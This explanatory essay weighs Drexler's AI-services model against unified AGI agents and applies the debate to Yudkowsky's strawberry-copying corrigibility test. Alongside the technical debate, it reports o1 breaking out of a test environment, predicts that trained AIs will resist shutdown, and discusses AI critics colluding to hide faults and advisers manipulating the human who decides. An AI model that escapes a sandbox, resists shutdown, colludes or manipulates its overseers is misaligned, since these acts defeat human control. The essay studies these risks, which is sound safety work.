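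In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) imagined a service that studies past ways of making paperclips and gives a human plans for making them 10% more effectively. If an agent could do much better, he expected pressure to build it, and he could not see why Drexler disagreed. He also wondered how far anyone can separate thinking from acting. Even a researcher has to choose which books to read and whose advice to seek, and an AI that can make such choices might eventually outperform one that can't.

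Companies have since worked hard to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, attributes this to demand from users and argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. The demand is a problem for Drexler's claim that agents add no compelling value, although many of the agents people buy still do jobs with a definite end, which his model allows.

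### Separate parts or one large model

Ngo summed up his objection as a dilemma in which powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he had doubts about the period after that.

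Ngo argued in part that many tasks don't divide cleanly. When he wrote about Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and he revised it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He did not object to modules, but thought that requiring humans to specify or understand each module's job would be much less efficient than letting training find the divisions. And if many services need the same mental abilities, it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system.

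Shah drew a similar lesson from deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training had beaten systems assembled from separately designed parts, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics. For any given task, he expected modular systems to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them once there was enough data and computing power. Drexler told him that the supposed advantage of AGI agents was an illusion created by hiding their mechanisms in an opaque box.

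A commenter on Shah's summary described a design between separate services and a single agent. One language model supplies a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers, and learns from the errors they all send back. The services still have separate jobs, but their training is linked. Shah largely agreed, and noted that the shared model would become harder for humans to interpret as it adapted to its users. A company could therefore sell distinct services while losing much of the transparency that Drexler wanted from them.

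Language models have since moved the technology closer to what Shah and Ngo expected. Revisiting his report in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that a single general technology now provided many kinds of service. He conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument about the complexity of AGI agents, because they show how one system can have very broad abilities. He kept his view of how people would use them. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so generality can make specialisation easier.

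Developers also run general models as teams of agents. Vaid describes a sharp rise in the use of such teams in 2026, in fields from scientific research to finance. Dividing work among many agents fits Drexler's picture, but the agents may all run on one general model, as they did in Vaid's networks.

There is still an economic case for using many different systems. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They expect a market of specialised agents, with other systems directing each task to a suitable one. This could keep many services in use, but a unified agent could still win the tasks where a small advantage is worth a high price, such as military planning or AI research.

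### Time to prepare

As a fallback, Drexler argues that services could protect the world even if somebody built a dangerous agent. In his view, a superintelligent agent, however capable, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else only if the rest of the world lacked comparable capabilities. Before such an agent existed, superintelligent services could design attacks and defences against each other in simulation, with rules favouring the attackers. People could then deploy the best defences with ample resources, and monitor anyone who might be acquiring dangerous physical capabilities. Drexler calls this "unopposed preparation".

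Dai questioned whether there would be time to use superintelligent services to contain an AGI agent. Once the services were available, someone could use them to design an agent, or assemble one from them, as soon as possible, so the agent might arrive almost together with the services. Dai thought Drexler was relying on the claim that an AGI agent needs conceptual breakthroughs, and found little support for that claim. Drexler's arguments suggested that agents would not come before services, but not that there would be a long gap between them.

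Shah suggested that there might be a gap because long-term planners were hard to build with the methods of 2019. Dai thought this plausible but did not find it in Drexler's report. Shah agreed that the matter was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. McCluskey suggested that responsible organisations might develop the most powerful planning services first and restrict access to them. He considered this plausible, but also one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

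The order in which services appear also matters. Dai worried that the services most important for safety would depend on many others and so arrive late, after it had become hard to limit access to the more basic ones. A service that solves technical problems could help someone build a weapon long before another service could judge how a new technology would affect society. In his 2023 review, Drexler wrote that language models may have made general agents more directly accessible than he had previously thought, which suggests there may be even less time to develop the safety services first.

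## Copying a strawberry and doing nothing else

For years Yudkowsky has used one small task to explain what he finds hard about controlling a very capable AI. He describes the task as putting "two strawberries identical down to the cellular but not molecular level" on a plate and then doing nothing else. Nobody can yet make such a pair, in which each cell of one strawberry has a counterpart in the other but the molecules inside the cells may differ.

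Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and later co-author, explains what each part of the task would show. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present biology, so an AI that did it would have to be very capable. If it copies the strawberry rather than doing something else, its developers can evidently direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, limits and shutdown. Soares says it might instead have learned a subtle human idea of what counts as doing nothing.

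"Nothing else" can't be literal, because the atoms have to come from somewhere and the computers use power. One defender of the test suggests filling a room with resources, or a football stadium if necessary. The AI passes if it makes the strawberry without greatly affecting or deliberately steering the world outside.

Soares expects ordinary training to fail this test. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play and to leave Minecraft's landscape intact. The training works until the system can master fields like bioengineering. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about effective reasoning, so he expects skill at reasoning to carry over to new fields. No comparable pressure moves the system's objectives toward the ones its developers intended, and accepting shutdown conflicts with almost any other goal it might have.

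His main evidence is an analogy with human evolution, and one reader replied with a different one. Matter and energy are equivalent, but someone before the industrial revolution would have been badly wrong to conclude that people would soon be manufacturing matter from energy, because the conversion takes so much energy. Scientific ability and the persistent pursuit of goals could likewise be related, and one could still arrive long before the other.

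### Curing cancer as many jobs

The two sections of Drexler's report that come closest to the strawberry problem don't mention it, so applying his model to it is an inference. One responds to an example Soares used elsewhere, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Soares pointed out that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments.

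Drexler replies that curing cancer involves many tasks. Some people develop techniques, run experiments and model cells, while others choose among competing proposals, treat patients or regulate the work. AI could take over a full range of these technical and managerial jobs, but he finds it hard to imagine developers giving them all to one generic system to learn. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical treatment, so a service that skipped the oversight would not have done its job. AI tools could also help the overseers, for example by describing a research proposal's likely consequences for people.

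Drexler accepts Bostrom's argument that nobody can safely give a self-improving AGI agent a broad goal, or even "seemingly narrow goals that might motivate catastrophic actions". Copying a strawberry is one of these seemingly narrow goals, and Drexler advises against giving it to such an agent at all. He says that if safe methods are nearly as fast as unsafe ones, unsafe development is best viewed as a problem of bad actors.

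Peter McCluskey was broadly sympathetic but found it hard to model how a world of AI services would handle the cancer case. He expected people to check each subtask, which might delay a cure by hours or months compared with an agent. He thought most people would accept the delay, but it unsettled him that the example came close to showing a real incentive to build an agent. He also thought the approach relied on experts who know how good their models of human approval are and who restrict access to the riskier services, and he didn't think it was close to idiot-proof.

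### The strawberry as an engineering project

Drexler's other closely related case is engineering design. He admits that a good AI design service would have the traits that worried Bostrom. It would model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, and it might recruit them as unwitting tools. He proposes dividing the work much as human engineers do. One service discusses the request with the client, and another turns the discussion into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Other services screen the results before anyone builds anything.

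Applied to the strawberry, his design would look roughly like this:

| Part | What it delivers | What its score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A description of the two fruits and of what the work must not touch | Whether it matches what the client meant |
| Specification | Tolerances, budget, site and permitted materials | Completeness and consistency |
| Design | Several methods, such as controlled growth or printing cell by cell | Simulated results within the specification |
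| Criticism | Faults and hazards in each method | Genuine faults found |
| Approval model | A forecast of what people would object to | Accuracy of the forecast |
| Human decision | One method, or none | No score |
| Fabrication | Two strawberries | Fidelity to the chosen method |

No component has the goal that two strawberries exist. The design service gets the same score even if nobody ever makes the fruit, and the fabrication equipment has no incentive to make a third. Each job ends when its product is ready, so doing nothing else no longer depends on one powerful mind choosing to stop. Each job also has its own time limit, which weakens any motive to gather resources.

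This sequence probably understates the work. Simulations of a whole fruit would be unreliable for a long time, so the design service would need real experiments and the project would repeat the loop many times. Drexler's architecture also stores new designs in a shared library, so the method for making the strawberries would remain after they rotted. One commenter on the problem suspected that anyone who could copy a strawberry could mass-produce identical humans without much more difficulty.

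The approval model is the least familiar part. Following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Drexler wants it to learn from the enormous written and filmed record of people doing things and other people reacting. His sources include news, court records, advice columns, sitcoms and moral philosophy, and he suggests a public contest to find difficult cases that the model gets wrong. The model would predict whether people would approve of an event, not whether the event will happen. It could reject a plan that includes kidnapping, but it would miss a harm that nobody had forecast. Unforeseen harms are a large part of the worry in a project with no precedent in biology.

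### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

A human decision is a weak safeguard if the design service has an incentive to manipulate the person deciding. Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results it would have if the client accepted it, rather than for its overall results, which also depend on whether the client accepts it.

Suppose a method is worth 10 units if the client uses it and nothing otherwise. The client has a 50% chance of accepting it if the adviser describes it frankly, and a 90% chance if the adviser plays down its risks. If developers score the adviser on overall results, a frank description averages 0.5 × 10 = 5 and a misleading one averages 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they score it on results given acceptance, both score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the client. In general, if plan a has probability q(a) of being accepted and expected value V(a) once in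 use, an adviser scored on overall results maximises q(a) × V(a), and one scored on results given acceptance maximises V(a) alone.

The second rule works only if acceptance carries no other information. If the best-equipped laboratories are the most likely to accept a certain pitch, an adviser can raise its average score by tailoring its pitches to them. To prevent this, developers would have to score each plan for fixed circumstances.

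Drexler recommends that advisers present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, since people's preferences may not reduce to one number. He acknowledges that removing the incentive to manipulate does not make the plans themselves good. He also warns that if companies compete on how much people like their advisers, the market will reward appealing advice over sound advice, as it already does with news.

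Training may also fail to produce the objective Drexler describes. Ngo and Yudkowsky touched on this in a written conversation in September 2021. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to object that developers who give feedback on plans select for plans that receive good feedback, which may not be good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but his own objection applied even if the developers got exactly what they asked for.

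### When critics would have to conspire

Drexler's second argument is that deceptive cooperation among many AI systems is fragile. If one design service hides a hazard, the deception succeeds only if the critics also miss it or keep quiet. He thinks collusion is easier when the systems are few, share histories and objectives, interact repeatedly, can see each other's actions, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier when it can succeed without every system taking part.

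Drexler argues that good engineering already favours conditions that disrupt collusion between AI systems. Developers who want better answers will use several competing AI designers and a varied set of AI critics, any one of which could expose a deception. They can also use frozen copies that keep no memory between problems, and give each copy only the information its job requires.

If five critics each had an independent 30% chance of missing or concealing a fault, all five would fail with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if they shared a blind spot that hid the fault 10% of the time, the chance of failure would be at least 10% however many critics the developers added. Diversity among the critics therefore matters more than how many there are. Vaid's teams of agents, described earlier, came closer to the conditions Drexler warns about, since most ran on one model and could read each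 other's work.

Drexler also considers a worst case in which almost isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and coordinate without communicating. He answers that systems this clever would also infer that specialised critics and competitors unlike themselves exist, and would see that joint deception was risky. That is plausible if the critics really are different, but it doesn't address a fault that none of them can recognise.

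### When the plan is the danger

Wei Dai's objection that a bounded planner could still write a catastrophic plan also applies to copying a strawberry. The most reliable plan a design service comes up with might begin with taking over a lot of laboratory equipment. Shah thought such subgoals would be easier to find and fix because they are "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He could imagine finding and fixing them becoming standard practice. Dai said he only vaguely understood Shah's point.

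Yudkowsky doubted that separating planning from acting makes a system much safer. When Ngo described a system that only writes plans for people to read, Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select them. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligence that designs nanomachines and sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory, and one whose sequences a person retypes into an email. He thought the danger came from a search strong enough to find plans that work, regardless of who or what carries them out.

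Ngo then proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky conceded that this could be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but pointed out that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical problem. In a later exchange with Ngo, he likewise said that a system that writes plans without carrying them out becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a motor.

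He thought some difficult tasks were more dangerous than others. He was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory, but not with one designing nanomachinery. Copying a strawberry seems closer to designing nanomachinery, because a solution has to work on physical matter.

Drexler's architecture addresses part of this. One service can understand people while a separate one designs the apparatus, so the design service can have detailed knowledge of cells but little of its operators. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed something similar, a system good at designing nanomachines but not at understanding or manipulating humans. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible, "but not by default". He compared it to building a car-driving AI that can handle red cars but not blue ones, when the two skills are nearly the same. He listed a narrow nanoengineer that never learns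 enough to understand the wider picture among the more plausible miracles that could save the situation, though he did not expect it. If developers run both services on one general model, as they often do now, the model that designs the apparatus also has the knowledge of people.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, raises the same worry by imagining a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. Most plans on the list fail. Most of those that work involve gathering power, and most ways of gathering power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them. Someone who asks for a hundred plans shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable. A careful reader could reject only the bad plans they recognised, and might have to read many before reaching a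 good one.

Ngo replied that the same argument could be made about beating a chess grandmaster, where it is plainly wrong. Any version of it needs to explain why it starts to hold at curing cancer and not at some much harder task. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how difficult a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. A third pointed out that chess programs are safe because programmers can describe the whole space of moves the programs search.

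Drexler's specification stage is meant to limit engineering options the way the rules of chess limit moves. A service that searches only for ways to arrange permitted materials in one room considers only some of the plans that could produce a strawberry. This is a good answer to the argument from counting plans, but only for what the specification covers. Nobody can list all the effects of a new biological process as a programmer can list chess moves, and the restriction weakens as the designers need more freedom.

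The person making the final decision may also understand too little to contribute. One commenter compared this to someone without a university education in mathematics suggesting proof strategies to Terence Tao. Dividing the problem into smaller ones might not help, because if the AI can do only week-long jobs, dividing up a project of many centuries is itself an enormous task. Progress will be slow unless that division is easy, in which case AI can do it without the human.

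### A strange test

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubts that we can learn much from the strawberry task about the alignment we need. He argues that even a well-aligned AI might fail to stop after copying the strawberry, because it would care about people, and about 1.8 people die every second that it does nothing. He also thinks that a mind that mainly values duplicating one strawberry is very unnatural, and that it would be hard to raise even a human to have that value. The habits of thought that led the AI to make the first strawberry would probably lead it to make another. He suspects that it would be far easier to build an AI that fills the future with dogs.

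A defender of the test replied that it resembles, in difficulty and kind, the uses of advanced AI that seem most promising to him. He meant pivotal acts, single interventions that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he says he doesn't intend, is to build nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. Such an act requires a very capable AI that stops completely when the task is done. When someone proposed making coffee in a stranger's kitchen as a more sensible test, the defender objected that a human could supervise every step or steer the robot by remote control.

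Another commenter questioned whether the task needs a superhuman mind. He sketched a programme that would start with genetically identical ovules and grow the fruit away from the plant, as researchers have already done with tomatoes. Scientists would strip the genome to a minimum, hold the environment constant, and use light to control when each cell divides. They would repeat this until two fruits came out the same. He guessed this would take a thousand people a hundred years. Someone objected that tiny differences would grow chaotically, so the fruit would need constant correction from inside. The commenter agreed that his method would probably fail, but expected the scientists to find better ones along the way.

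That estimate is 100,000 person-years of mostly fiddly laboratory work, the sort of job Drexler's services would suit. If it is roughly right, AI could make the result much easier to obtain by speeding up many modest tasks, without asking people to trust any large step they don't understand. If the task instead depends on some radically new nanotechnology, people would again face the full difficulty of checking the design.

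Yudkowsky's example tests whether people can point a very capable agent at an arbitrary task and have it stop. Services avoid that question, along with Turner's complaint about unnatural goals, because no component has to value strawberries. The task itself only requires two matching strawberries and an otherwise undisturbed world. A collection of services might achieve that without teaching anyone how to make an agent stop, and competition may lead companies to build such agents anyway.
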